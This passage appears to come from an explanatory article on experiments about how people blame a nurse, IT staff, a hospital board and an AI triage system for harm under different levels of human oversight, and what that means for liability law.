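Responsibility ratings for Astra were effectively the same in all three versions. Ratings for the nurse, the IT staff and the board were very similar whether the nurse was in or on the loop, but changed when the nurse was out of it. The change was very large for the nurse (d above 1.39) and fairly large for the IT staff and the board (d above 0.73).

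With about 87 people per version, the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop. The second experiment had twice as many participants and found the same general pattern, so a difference of that size is less likely. People seem to care whether a human could have stopped the system, and much less about whether that person had to approve each decision.

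The second experiment also varied whether the hospital met two conditions that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven set for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the reasons that the people in charge would consider decisive, and at least one person must understand its abilities, limits and likely effects. When the hospital failed to meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff about 0.3 standard deviations more responsible and the board about 0.4, but their ratings of the nurse barely changed.

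That last result is a reason not to base law on public judgments of blame. A nurse who works with a system that nobody in the hospital understands is less likely to spot its mistakes, so it would be fair to blame the nurse less, but participants apparently didn't. Kneer refers to the legal philosopher John Danaher's idea of a retribution gap, in which people want someone punished for harm a machine caused but nobody is a fitting target. The nearest employee could become the target by default. A liability rule that followed these judgments would encourage hospitals to put a nurse next to the machine but give them little reason to let the nurse understand it.

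According to *In the loop, out of sync*, regulators and scholars put considerable emphasis on the difference between a human in the loop and one on it. In the triage result, ordinary people were indifferent to that distinction. It can still matter, because a nurse who checks every decision may catch errors that a nurse who only watches would miss. But regulators should expect to have to explain the distinction, particularly if a hospital's liability depends on it.

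These papers recommend that policymakers pay attention to public judgments, but they don't identify any liability law that already relies on the experiments. They also don't connect the findings to any company's published rules for its models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A lawmaker who wanted to use the findings would first have to decide whether public blame is a reason to make someone liable or only a way to predict what a jury will do.
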